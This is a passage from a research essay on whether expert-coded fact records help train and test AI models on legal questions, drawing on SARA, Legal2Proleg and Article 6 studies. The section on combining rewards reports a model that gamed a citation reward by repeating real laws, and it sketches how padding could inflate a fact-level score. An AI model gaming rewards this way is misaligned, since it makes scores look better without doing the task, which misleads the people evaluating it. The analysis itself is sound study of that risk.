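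An expert could do the same with Ana's story by changing "on weekdays" to "every night since March". The income and the daughter stay the same, so the expert only has to reconsider the entries about the cousin. Unlike a change of income, this edit adds a characterization problem. Such edits would still miss living arrangements that the experts don't think of.

### Correcting a model's draft

Generating a draft costs very little. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies opinions in text, not law, estimates about $0.36 per example for a commercial frontier model and at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted one. Even at the higher price, drafts for 1,000 stories would cost $360. If correcting a draft took each expert 10 minutes instead of 30, the estimate would fall from $110,000 to about $44,000, assuming the same number of disputes.

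How much time experts save by checking a model's draft annotations depends on the kind of draft. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) tested whether models could find the sentences in negligence cases that experts had marked as legal reasoning. DeepSeek found about as much of that reasoning as two other models but selected more than twice as many sentences, so an expert would have much more to check.

Omissions are harder to check because the reviewer has no line to correct. Blass and Forbus used software to turn 88 court cases into logic for *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* (2022). Given "the plaintiff climbed to the balcony", such software might record a climb that ends at the balcony but not that the plaintiff is now on it, which matters for trespass. They wrote 200 rules to fill such gaps. People also had to simplify every text beforehand and choose among the software's possible readings.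 Current language models need less of this preparation, but they can still leave out a fact that a reader takes for granted.

A draft may also anchor the expert, so that their coding stays closer to it than if they had started from a blank page. If a model lists the cousin as a household member, an expert who would have left the cousin out may decide that the entry is defensible and keep it. If both coders see the same draft, they may also agree with each other more often, but the higher kappa would be weak evidence that the record is right.

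Shen and colleagues had their workers relabel the data while looking at labels drafted by a language model. They claim this sped up the work and caused no false negatives, but they present no measurement with the claim. Published figures on how strongly drafts anchor legal experts would be useful here. KoBLEX's pace of under two minutes per item left its experts little time to reconsider a legal question from the beginning, though it doesn't prove that they accepted too much.

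For MAUD, an outside attorney answered 440 questions from ten contracts and disagreed with the gold answer on three. After talking to the annotation team, the attorney accepted the team's answer on all three. The team may well have been right each time, but the attorney may also have deferred to the people who wrote the answers.

A project can measure anchoring by planting errors in otherwise good drafts. If it adds 40 wrong entries and the experts correct 30, a quarter remain. Some experts should code the same stories without a draft, to show how many of those mistakes experts would have made anyway.

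CUAD used software in a safer order, after the students had labeled the contracts. A contract review tool listed clauses the students had not marked, and the team added the correct ones. They repeated this until nearly all the remaining suggestions were wrong. For coded facts, this order would catch omissions without influencing the first coding, but it would save none of the expert's initial time. A reasonable compromise is to let the model draft names, dates and amounts and leave household membership blank.

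### Sending experts only the uncertain cases

The remaining option is to let a model code the easy stories without an expert. The model could code each story five times, and experts would see only the stories where the five records differ. As Kordjamshidi and colleagues note, earlier work on SARA substantially reduced tax penalties by referring uncertain cases to experts. But that work was about answering tax questions, where an expert's time goes to one taxpayer, whereas an error in a gold mapping can affect everything a model later learns from that mapping.

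Coding and adjudication would cost $40,000 if 300 of the 1,000 stories went to two experts and those 300 contained all 200 disputes. This approach has the same weakness as a formal checker. If the model always counts guests, its five records of Ana's story agree, so no expert sees them.

Experts should therefore also code a random sample of the stories for which the model's records agree with each other, without seeing those records. Coding 50 such stories twice adds $5,000 before adjudication. If the model's records are wrong for 5% of these stories, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one error. One error would show that the problem exists, but estimating how common it is takes a larger sample, preferably with extra stories about guests and other contested categories.

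## Experiments with gold mappings

Whether gold mappings justify their cost depends on how much they improve a model. The most direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same stories, one with the experts' coded facts and the other with only the final answers. Nobody appears to have done this with legal cases. Existing experiments train models to extract the facts, put gold cases in a prompt, or reward another intermediate step, such as citing the right section of law.

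### Training a model on the facts

Holzenberger and Van Durme trained five extraction models on 206 SARA stories. Each started from a different pretrained language model, all of them small by current standards. The researchers then ran the encoded statutes on the facts that each model extracted from the test stories:

| Source of the facts | F1 on the facts | Yes/no questions correct | Tax amounts correct |
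|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT | 87.0 | 89% | 60% |
| LegalBERT, a version trained on more text | 82.7 | 86% | 60% |
| RoBERTa | 82.0 | 79% | 40% |
| BERT | 77.4 | 81% | 45% |
| T5 | 61.4 | 76% | 25% |
| Gold facts | | 97% | 90% |

The F1 scores are averages over five training runs and cover only the facts that the method could extract. The last row uses the same reduced set of gold facts.

An F1 of 87.0 is high for so few stories, since a fact counted only if it matched the gold record exactly. The two best models had already been trained on legal text, which probably helped, although the one trained on more of it did worse.

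On yes/no questions, the best model came fairly close to the gold facts. On tax amounts, it got 12 of 20 right, compared with 18 for the gold facts. One reason is that a tax calculation needs many facts. If it depends on five facts and the model finds each one 91% of the time, which was its average recall, it will find all five in only about 62% of stories, assuming the misses are independent. Missing facts cause fewer errors on yes/no questions, because a missing fact often leads to a "no" that happens to be correct.

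Holzenberger and Van Durme examined the models' errors in six test stories. The models nearly always found the word that marks an event, and gave it the right type at least 90% of the time. They had more trouble with details such as dates and amounts. Sometimes they missed one, and sometimes they added one, for example by treating every number after a dollar sign as the amount of the same event. Stories with more events had more of these errors.

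Models with a higher F1 tended to produce more right answers. The correlation was 0.80 for yes/no questions and 0.88 for tax amounts, where 1 would put all the models on a straight line. Five models are too few to be confident about this, and the 95% interval for the 0.80 runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. T5 has a large influence because it was worst at everything, and without it the correlations fall to about 0.75 and 0.65. RoBERTa extracted facts better than BERT but led to fewer right answers on both kinds of question.

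Some positive correlation is expected because the program computes its answers from the facts. The correlation suggests that better extraction improves the answers, but it doesn't show that experts should label facts instead of answers.

Earlier models worked from the text of the statutes without the Prolog program and scored between 55% and 71% on the yes/no questions. GPT-3 scored 71%, the same as a blank record. Some of the improvement to 89% must come from the encoded statutes, which the earlier models lacked.

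### Gold cases in the prompt

Jurayj and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on SARA's 100 tax cases. In one setup, a model read the statutes in English and wrote both the rules and the facts in Prolog. In another, the model received the experts' encoded statutes and the five most similar gold cases, so it only had to write the facts of the new case. Answers had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run or took more than 10 seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

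The table also shows how many cases each model got right when it calculated the tax directly, without Prolog:

| Model | Direct: right | From scratch: right / wrong / unanswered | With gold material: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
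| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 1 / 43 / 56 | 70 / 27 / 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 43 | 2 / 1 / 97 | 29 / 57 / 14 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13 | 2 / 17 / 81 | 42 / 38 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 38 | 1 / 2 / 97 | 47 / 33 / 20 |

The gold material helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 went from 39 correct answers to 87, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 11 to 78. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as V3, only went from 38 to 40.

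Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to work through the steps of a problem, which Prolog already does, and get worse at the simpler job of imitating the examples. That may partly explain R1's result, but GPT-5 and o3 also reason at length, and both did well with the gold material. R1 may also have had trouble writing valid Prolog, since 44 of its programs gave no answer. Of the 56 that did, 40 were right.

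Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe this experiment much more negatively. They report that GPT-4.1 got only 38 answers right with the gold rules, and they conclude that the Prolog approach doesn't beat direct answering. The 38 comes from a stricter setup, in which an answer counted only if a program written from scratch and one written with the gold material agreed on it. With the gold material alone, GPT-4.1 got 87 answers right.

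#### Which part of the gold material helped

The experiment supplied the encoded statutes and the gold cases together, so it can't show how much the cases contributed. The cases would be hard to use alone because their facts are written for one encoding of the statutes. But a model can be given the encoded statutes without the cases, and other studies give some idea of the results.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also used the encoded statutes. Their prompt for tax calculations explains the schema in words and short fragments of code, but it contains no complete gold case. GPT-4.1 got 81% of 96 tax cases exactly right this way, and GPT-5 got 83%. Both scores are only a few points lower than in the earlier experiment.

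In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tried roughly the opposite, giving models complete example programs, written by language models, but no encoded statutes to build on. On 35 hard SARA tax cases, the examples raised GPT-4.1 from 7% to 24%, but o3 fell from 44% to 15% and GPT-5.1 from 44% to 33%. None of the other five models gained more than two points. Many of the results are uncertain by roughly 15 points. Examples helped much more with airline baggage fees, where o3 rose from 19% to 91%, perhaps because it could copy a working version of the fee rules.

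These results suggest that most of the jump in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment came from the encoded statutes, and that a good written guideline can provide much of the gold cases' benefit. The prompts and test cases differed too much to be sure. Testing this would require running the same model on the same test cases with the encoded statutes, once with the gold cases and once without.

The gold cases also had favorable conditions. SARA's tax stories were built by combining pairs of existing ones, so the five nearest cases may share whole sentences with the story the model has to code. A benefits office would rarely have five cases on file that closely match Ana's household.

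#### More answers, more expensive mistakes

The number of right answers doesn't show how much the wrong ones cost. Jurayj and colleagues estimated an average cost per case, counting any tax overpaid, a 20% penalty on serious underpayments, and $270 for every case that a system leaves to a human preparer. For Qwen2.5, the gold material raised the number of right answers from 2 to 42 but also raised the average cost from $490 to $4,676. The cost rose because 38 of the programs written with the gold material ran and gave a wrong amount, while most of those written without it didn't run, so those cases went to a human preparer at $270 each.

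Asking a model twice reduces this risk. When the researchers accepted GPT-4.1's answer only if two separately written programs agreed, right answers fell from 87 to 81 and wrong ones from 8 to 5. The average cost fell from $248 to $40, although the $248 figure is very uncertain because a few large errors account for most of it. GPT-5 had the lowest cost, about $16 with a single program, compared with $47 for the best system without gold material.

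None of these figures comes from comparing the models' facts with the gold facts. An exact tax amount is hard to reach by accident. Always answering $0, for example, would be right in only 5 of the 100 cases. Most of GPT-4.1's 87 right answers therefore probably rest on adequate facts, but a wrong entry that doesn't affect the tax would go unnoticed.

Other systems build the formal records without any gold mappings. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) describes one in which language models construct a formal vocabulary from the tax code and apply it to SARA's 96 tax cases in the LegalBench collection. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues, the system scored 79% with GPT-4.1 and 87.5% with o4-mini, but any amount within 10% of the correct one counted as right. These scores are therefore hard to compare with results that require an exact match.

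### Memorized cases and changed numbers

SARA has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen its stories and answers during training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. Each question shows a SARA case alongside three versions with a few ordinary words changed, such as "for the year 2015" instead of "during the year 2015". The model has to pick the original or say that none of the options is the original. The researchers also corrected for any tendency to prefer certain positions in the list.

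After a correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 between 64% and 73% depending on its settings, and GPT-4o between 25% and 29%. These figures measure how well a model recognizes the wording, not how much of the dataset it has memorized. A model might also pick the original because it sounds more natural than the altered versions, although the researchers tried to make all the options equally plausible.

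Models that recognized more of the wording also tended to do better at answering yes/no questions directly. Gemini 3 Pro got 95% of them right and GPT-4.1 got 86%. The link was weak when the models only coded the facts. As Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the high scores. Newer models were probably trained on more copies of SARA, but they are also better at reasoning.

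SARA+, their set of altered cases, is a better test because the old answers no longer apply once the numbers change. Averaged over the 12 models they tested, the results are:

| Type of question | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about amounts | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
| Tax owed | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| Yes/no questions without calculation | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

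The altered versions change numbers in both the stories and the law. For questions that need no calculation, they change only the wording of the stories.

Accuracy on yes/no questions about amounts dropped by 15 points with direct answers, but by only 2 points with the Prolog route. Memorization would explain the difference well, but the altered questions may also be harder. In the altered "no" cases, the stated amount is only 1% to 5% off, so a small arithmetic mistake can change the answer, and Prolog makes no such mistakes if the facts are right.

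The Prolog results were more stable for some models than for others. On tax owed, o4-mini fell from 85% to 70% even though Prolog did the calculation, while GPT-5 rose from 83% to 89%. These swings are hard to explain, since copying $380,000 should be no harder than copying $326,332. People checked only some of the altered cases, so undetected mistakes could be one cause.

### Where coding the facts does worse

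The Prolog route is weaker than direct answering on the 172 yes/no questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. The 12 models scored between 76% and 81% when they coded the facts, and between 83% and 92% when they answered directly. Each model did better when answering directly, by 6 to 16 points.

The SARA paper showed that the statute program answers all of these questions correctly when it has the right facts, so the errors come from coding the facts. The difficulty may be characterization, because these questions depend on family relationships, homes and jobs, and deciding what to record about those takes more judgment than recording dollar amounts. If so, the errors would be direct evidence that models struggle with the step that experts are best placed to teach.

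However, SARA's stories often use the statute's own terms, so there are few decisions like the one about Ana's cousin. At least three other things could explain much of the gap.

One source of error is the schema. If Bob is Alice's son, Bob must be coded as the "agent" and Alice as the "patient". Even if a model understands the story, swapping these roles makes the program treat Alice as Bob's child. For payments, the payer is the agent and the recipient is the patient. Kordjamshidi and colleagues explained these conventions in their prompt because a model can't easily work them out from the code.

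Missing facts are also more harmful in Prolog. A model that answers directly can assume that a child who lives with her mother in March still lives there in April. The program can use this fact only if it is recorded or written into the rules. Because the program treats anything unrecorded as false, missing facts mostly turn a "yes" into a "no". If the questions were evenly split and this were the only problem, an average score of 79% would mean that the models got every "no" right and only about 57% of the "yes" questions. Separate scores for the two answers would test this, but Kordjamshidi and colleagues report only the overall score.

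Finally, the direct answers may still benefit from memorization. Rewording the stories barely affected the direct answers, but it didn't change which answers were correct, so a model that recognizes a reworded story can still reproduce a memorized answer.

Dou and colleagues found a similar pattern on 30 hard yes/no cases from SARA. Seven of their eight models did better when they answered directly than when they wrote Prolog, with or without examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 when it answered directly and at most 44 with Prolog, on a scale that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no". These models had to write the rules as well as the facts, so either could have caused the errors.

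The simplest way to find the cause would be to compare the models' facts with SARA's existing gold facts for all 172 stories and sort the differences into swapped roles, missing facts and wrong legal categories. Better instructions might fix the swapped roles. Only the wrong categories would be an argument for paying experts to code more stories.

### Rewards between the story and the answer

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on legal cases by rewarding it for matching experts' coded facts. In the closest work, the reward depends on the answers that generated programs produce or on the laws that a model cites.

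Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reference programs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the program's final answer. Training improved the model's Prolog, but its final answers improved only a little, and it still couldn't solve the hard cases reliably.

This is a weak test of gold mappings for two reasons. The model had to write the rules and the facts together, so the effect of the facts can't be separated from that of the rules. Xiao and Cai's audit also found spurious successes among the reference programs.

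#### Rewarding the right citations

*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* comes closest to a fact-level reward. Part of its reward is the F1 between the sections of law that a model cites and a gold list. For one of the models, OpenThaiGPT, the researchers also tried training without any reward for the quality of the answer:

| Training of OpenThaiGPT | Citation F1 | Coverage of the reference answer | Citation F1 on tax rulings |
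|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning on gold answers and citations | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Reward for citations only | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Reward for citations and similarity to the reference answer | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

The first two columns of scores are for general business law, the subject of the training questions. The last column is for harder tax questions that the model had not trained on.

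Rewarding citations alone improved them but made the answers slightly worse. Rewarding the answers as well improved the citations further. If this carries over to coded facts, rewarding both facts and answers would be safer than rewarding facts alone.

The Thai result may not carry over to statute encodings, because a Thai model can cite the right section and still write a poor answer. With a statute encoding, the program derives the answer from the coded facts, so the reasoning will be sound if the facts and rules are correct.

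Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same gold citations, but on the tax questions fine-tuning nearly halved the citation F1, while reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised it. Typhoon2, another model with additional Thai training, gained even more from the combined reward, going from 0.13 to 0.21. A general Qwen model without such training got worse on the tax questions under every method, including reinforcement learning.

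The experiment has no comparison run that rewards only the answer, so it can't show what the gold citations added. The argument for fact-level rewards depends on that comparison more than on any other.

#### Combining and exploiting rewards

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model mainly on Chinese court cases. The main reward was for performance on the legal task. They added six others for qualities such as correct formatting, a formal style, citing real laws, and citing laws that support the conclusion. One of the six checked whether a structured answer had all the required fields with the right data types, but not whether the values were correct.

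Adding all the extra rewards together made little difference. The model averaged 0.7667 before reinforcement learning, 0.7684 with the main reward alone and 0.7671 with all seven. It scored highest, at 0.7786, when the researchers used one extra reward at a time, dropped it once progress stalled, and went back to the best version of the model so far. The differences are small, but they suggest that more feedback on intermediate steps doesn't automatically improve results.

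One of the rewards, the share of citations that referred to a real law, also shows how a model can exploit a score. With this reward switched on throughout training, the share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's performance at applying the right law barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to cite the same real laws repeatedly, which raised the number of citations per response from about 3 to more than 12 and made invented laws a smaller share of the total.

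A carelessly designed fact-level reward would have the same weakness. A coding of Ana's household that wrongly includes the cousin has three correct facts out of four, for a precision of 0.75. If the model repeats `household_member(ana)` eight more times and the scorer counts every line, precision rises to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the error remains. Removing duplicates before scoring fixes this problem, but a model could still add true but useless facts if the gold mapping contains any that are easy to guess.

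Hu and colleagues also tested their model on SARA's tax cases, where training reduced its error from 8.1 to 1.8. GPT-5.1 had an error of 7.1 by the same measure, even though Kordjamshidi and colleagues found that it got 82% of the amounts exactly right. Probably either the measure gives a lot of weight to a few very large mistakes or the two teams used very different prompts. Either way, the measure is a poor guide to how many taxpayers would get the right bill.

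#### What a fact-level reward would do in training

The Thai researchers and Hu and colleagues both used GRPO, the algorithm that Heydari and Leowald also propose. It judges each sampled output against the others for the same prompt:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

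Suppose a model codes Ana's story eight times and adds the cousin in four of the codings. With an answer-only reward, all eight get 1, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the story. The combined reward from the earlier example gives 1.00 to the codings without the cousin and 0.93 to those with the cousin. The average is 0.965 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the difference of 0.07 is enough to produce advantages of +1 and −1.

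But the algorithm would penalize a harmless difference just as heavily. If the other four codings differed from the gold record only in calling the daughter "child", their advantage would also be −1. A scorer that accepts synonyms therefore matters more here than the small differences in F1 suggest, because the algorithm magnifies any remaining differences in score.

### Full records against answers alone

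Yih and colleagues made a comparison in semantic parsing that is missing in law. They trained systems on the same questions, with either expert-written queries or answers alone, and found that the queries raised F1 by about five points. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives more detail on their dataset, which has 3,098 training questions and 1,639 test questions about a large public database. People who knew how the database worked wrote the queries and updated the answers. Writing the queries exposed problems with the data, much as recoding SARA did. About 18.5% of the original questions had no answer in the database.

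The advantage of full records later shrank, though. *Neural Symbolic Machines* presents a system that learned from answers alone and closed much of the gap on the same dataset. *Toward Code Generation* (2021), a survey, mentions an earlier parser that also learned from answers and was competitive with fully supervised ones on questions about US geography. Better ways of learning from answers could reduce the value of gold mappings in law too.

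Learning from answers alone would probably be harder for yes/no legal questions, where many wrong records lead to the right answer.

SARA has nearly everything needed to run the same comparison in law. Researchers could train one model on the stories with only the answers, another with only the gold facts, and a third with both, then score all three on both answers and facts. The main obstacle is the small test set, which has 100 yes/no questions and 20 on tax amounts. Reliably telling 85% accuracy from 90% takes roughly 700 questions per model, or fewer if the models answer the same questions. Changing the numbers in the stories would produce more questions but no new decisions about who belongs to a household, so the experiment would also need new stories and experts to code them.

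## Contracts, human rights and other law

New stories could also come from areas of law outside tax and benefits. Researchers have for decades turned contract disputes, human rights complaints and court opinions into structured records, though seldom to train a model with rewards. These records vary widely in how much legal judgment the coder put into each entry, which largely determines what a model could learn from them.

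### Contracts in PROLEG

PROLEG is a variant of Prolog based on a Japanese doctrine, presupposed ultimate fact theory, which judges use to decide cases when they have incomplete information. Lawyers write the rules and exceptions once, and someone adds the facts of each case. A simplified rule about sales might look like this:

```
must_pay(Buyer, Seller) <= sale_contract(Buyer, Seller).
exception(must_pay(Buyer, Seller), cancelled(Buyer, Seller)).
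cancelled(Buyer, Seller) <= fraud_fact(Seller, Buyer).
```

The buyer must pay if there is a contract, unless the seller's fraud entitles the buyer to cancel it. If the record doesn't mention fraud, the exception doesn't apply and the buyer must pay. Treating a missing fact as false caused a problem in SARA's story about Bob, but it makes more sense in a civil trial, where a party who relies on an exception usually has to prove it.

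PROLEG doesn't make it easier to decide which facts a story supports. In *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning*, Nguyen, Toni and colleagues (2023) invent a law whose main condition is friendship and apply it to two people who have collaborated for a while and are on good terms. It is unclear whether they count as friends and whether an exception applies. One option is to give each fact a probability, such as 0.51 for the friendship and 0.73 for the exception. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the designer must first decide whether these numbers describe the facts or the chance that the law applies.

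#### The Legal2Proleg dataset

*Legal2LogicICL* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Legal2Proleg, a dataset that pairs short contract disputes with PROLEG facts. Annotators started from a legal issue and an example case. Under expert supervision, they wrote the rules that connect the contract to the possible outcome, coded the facts of the case, and then turned the case into templates with blanks for the parties, objects and dates. A language model helped write more templates and fill in the blanks, and annotators who knew the legal issue accepted or rejected its suggestions.

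The result is much more varied than LegalCaseNER, an earlier dataset from 2023:

| | LegalCaseNER | Legal2Proleg |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | about 6,300 | about 1,000 |
| Templates | 947 | 1,057 |
| Vocabulary of the templates | 264 | 2,897 |
| Legal issues | 4 | 24 |
| Unique facts | 6 | 114 |
| Types of contract | purchase | purchase, lease, loan, copyright |

Xue and colleagues use the gold records as examples in a prompt. Their best setup combines three cases that resemble the new story with three templates that resemble it once the names and objects are gone. They compare this with the method from the older project, which is also called LegalCaseNER. It trains a small model to label phrases as, say, the lender or the due date, and builds the facts from those labels. An answer counts as correct only if the whole record matches the gold one:

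| Test | Trained labeling model | Prompt with gold examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal2Proleg, 80% of stories available | 88.5% | 95% (Phi-4) |
| Legal2Proleg, 20% of stories available | 16.6% | 83% (Phi-4) |
| LegalCaseNER, 80% of stories available | 99.5% | 89.8% (Qwen3-14B) |

LegalCaseNER uses the same templates in its training and test sets, which probably explains the trained model's near-perfect score. In Legal2Proleg, none of the test set's templates appear among the available stories. With unfamiliar templates and little training data, the labeling model made elementary mistakes. In one story, it labeled the word "the" as an asset and the date a breach was discovered as a due date.

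Accuracy rose with more examples in the prompt. Qwen3-8B got 71% of the records right with three gold cases, 80% with five, and 85% with three cases and three templates. Choosing varied examples instead of the closest ones added only about one point.

Unseen templates are an easier test than the phrase suggests, because the researchers split the templates at random and most of the 24 legal issues probably appear on both sides of the split. Even 20% of the stories would average eight or nine per issue. The scores are good evidence that a model can code a familiar kind of dispute in new words, but they don't show how it would handle a kind that no expert has coded. Holding out whole legal issues would test that.

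Exact matching also understates the models' accuracy. In one run, GPT-5.2 got 38 records wrong, 17 of them because of details such as writing "the laptop" where the gold record has "a laptop". Xue and colleagues attribute these mismatches largely to inconsistency among the annotators. They also report a softer score, which requires the right structure but compares names and objects by similarity of meaning. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98% on this score, compared with 83% on exact matching. As a training reward, the softer score would need an extra check that each party has the right role, because a coding that swaps the lender and the borrower would still get partial credit even though it reverses the case.

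#### A breach recorded as a fact

In the paper's main example, a health organization gives medical supplies to a hospital under a supply agreement, for treating patients. The hospital passes them on to outside clinics without consent and then runs short. The gold record includes these entries:

```
borrowing_agreement("a supply agreement").
violation_of_agreement("The hospital", "a supply agreement").
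owned_by("medical supplies", "the health organization").
harm_fact("a shortage of supplies during a critical time", "the health organization").
```

"Violation of agreement" is a legal conclusion. The story doesn't quote the agreement, and the clinics presumably treated patients too, so the hospital's lawyer could dispute whether the hospital broke the terms. The annotator already decided that question when writing the fact, so the program only has to combine this entry with the others to reach its result.

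The other entries also contain legal judgments. Bandages and drugs are used up, so calling the arrangement "borrowing" is a choice, and it matters who owned the supplies after delivery. The rules treat the shortage as damage to the health organization's reputation, although the story mentions only the effect on patient care.

A model can learn to produce such entries without learning to interpret a contract. If stories of this kind nearly always end in a breach, it can write `violation_of_agreement` whenever it recognizes the type of dispute. This is a real possibility because the annotators had to construct scenarios that cover different types of breach. Testing the model on paired stories, such as one where the hospital shares the supplies without consent and one where the agreement allows sharing, would reveal this shortcut.

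As with Ana's household, the schema could record the smaller facts of what the hospital did and what the contract permits, and the program could compare them. If a clause required the hospital to act "in good faith", an expert would still have to judge whether it did.

### Human rights complaints

Researchers at the University of Liverpool used a different kind of record for Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Their model is a tree whose lowest level consists of specific factors, which are typical patterns of fact with legal significance. These determine broader factors, which determine legal issues such as whether the court was independent, and the issues determine whether the state violated the article. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, report that the model matched the actual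 decisions in 97% of cases on the first attempt.

In such a model, a user decides which of the lowest-level factors are present. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, treat this as a separate stage of legal reasoning, after a court establishes the facts and before it resolves the issues. They call it factor ascription, and it is much the same task as characterization.

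For *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (2023), Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon had 27 final-year law students code 695 Article 6 cases to train a model for this stage. The students recorded whether each of 5 issues and 18 broader factors was satisfied, was not satisfied, or didn't come up. The researchers left out 34 more specific factors because a pilot had shown that coding them took too much concentration. The students worked at roughly two to three times the expected pace, partly because they read only the section with the court's legal reasoning.

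*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) reports that student annotators reached raw agreement of 90% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57. Chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, mainly because most factors don't come up in most cases. Students who had taken a course on the European Convention on Human Rights agreed only slightly more than those who hadn't (0.60 against 0.58). The researchers had no expert gold standard to compare the labels with, so they could measure only how consistent the students were.

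The court's reasoning also helped the students, because it already characterized the events. In another experiment, 41 students read the facts of cases and predicted whether the court would find a violation. Kappa was 0.26 for those who had the tree and 0.24 for those who didn't. Predicting an outcome is a different task, and these students had less training, so the gap has more than one cause. Still, it suggests that 0.57 is too much to expect from people who have to characterize raw facts themselves.

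Using a court's reasoning to label its factual narrative is a promising way to get training data. The students took their labels from the legal section, so they did not have to decide difficult questions of human rights law that the judges had already answered. Mumford and colleagues then trained models to predict those labels from the facts, and the models did best on factors that came up often. One weakness is that courts write their account of the facts after reaching a decision, so the account may already reflect the outcome, as Collenette and colleagues note. A new complaint from an applicant would be harder to code.

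According to Mumford and colleagues, an earlier hybrid system decided more than 90% of cases correctly when people supplied the factors, but less than 70% when software did. On SARA's yes/no questions, replacing gold facts with a model's facts lowered the score by 8 points. The hybrid system predates current language models, so its loss would probably be smaller today, but a model of Article 6 is unlikely to keep its 97% accuracy once software chooses the factors.

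### Trade secrets and torts

Factors have a longer history in US trade secret law. Two systems, HYPO and its successor CATO, compare a new dispute with decided cases by the factors they share. CATO has 26 factors, each favoring one side. For example, a signed nondisclosure agreement favors the company claiming the secret, and disclosure at a public event favors the defendant.

The definitions can be subtle. One factor applies if a competitor *could* have worked out the information by taking the product apart, and another applies if the defendant *did*. The facts may support either factor without the other, so a coder who confuses them can help the wrong argument.

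Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether language models represent these factors internally. They used nearly 7,000 short passages that each express a factor and 901 that express none. Language models wrote and labeled the passages, and a human check of 220 agreed with all but three labels. For every factor, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations almost perfectly separated passages with the factor from those without it.

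A classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words did almost as well. In the passages for "no security measures", for instance, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. The wording reveals the answer, much as it does in SARA's stories when they use the tax code's own terms. A real company might have a password policy that half its staff ignore, and a lawyer would have to decide whether that counts as a security measure. Agreement of 98.6% on the artificial passages is little evidence of agreement on that question.

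Factor records alone may not be enough to predict a result, either. *JusticeBot* (2023) mentions a machine learning model that had difficulty predicting the outcomes of new cases from annotated factors. The JusticeBot system instead sorts earlier cases by the steps in the judges' reasoning, so users can see how courts have applied a criterion. A few decisions about regular guests would probably help someone in Ana's position more than a prediction.

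Blass and Forbus's tort dataset uses real Illinois decisions on assault, battery, trespass and self-defense. They wrote rules to fill in what any reader would take for granted. They tried to keep legal conclusions out of these rules but found the line hard to draw. For example, whether one person touched another sounds like common sense, but battery can depend on it.

In eleven of Blass and Forbus's cases, the appeal court did not know which of two versions of the facts was true, so it said what the law would require for each. Blass and Forbus turned each of these cases into two records. Such pairs would be valuable in any collection of gold mappings because they show which facts matter to the legal result, on a court's authority and without an expert having to invent a variation.

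### Existing databases of court opinions

Political scientists and legal scholars have coded many thousands of US court opinions by hand. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2024) used two such collections, on the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals, to create 260 classification tasks. A small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on these codings did better than GPT-4 on almost all the tasks, usually by more than ten percentage points. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to apply a legal codebook from expert coding.

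Most of these variables describe an opinion, however. They record things like the area of law, the type of party that appealed, and whether the decision was liberal or conservative. A statute encoding needs to know what happened before anyone made a decision. If Ana's claim went to a tribunal, the two kinds of record might look like this:

| Variable about the opinion | Input to the statute encoding |
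|---|---|
| Issue: household membership | The cousin sleeps at the flat five nights a week |
| Appellant: an individual | Ana earns 1,400 a month |
| Winner: Ana | The cousin is not a household member |

A program can't calculate Ana's allowance from the left column. Researchers also can't check the variables the way SARA's facts were checked, by running them through a program to see whether they lead to the official result. The tribunal's opinion states who won, so a model can find the answer in the text without applying the law to Ana's household.

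A database could still supply gold entries if it recorded what the court decided on each legal element. A variable such as "the court found that the guest was a household member" could be the label and the testimony the input. Someone would have to separate the testimony from the findings first, as with the food assistance hearings.

### Whether precedent settles the categories

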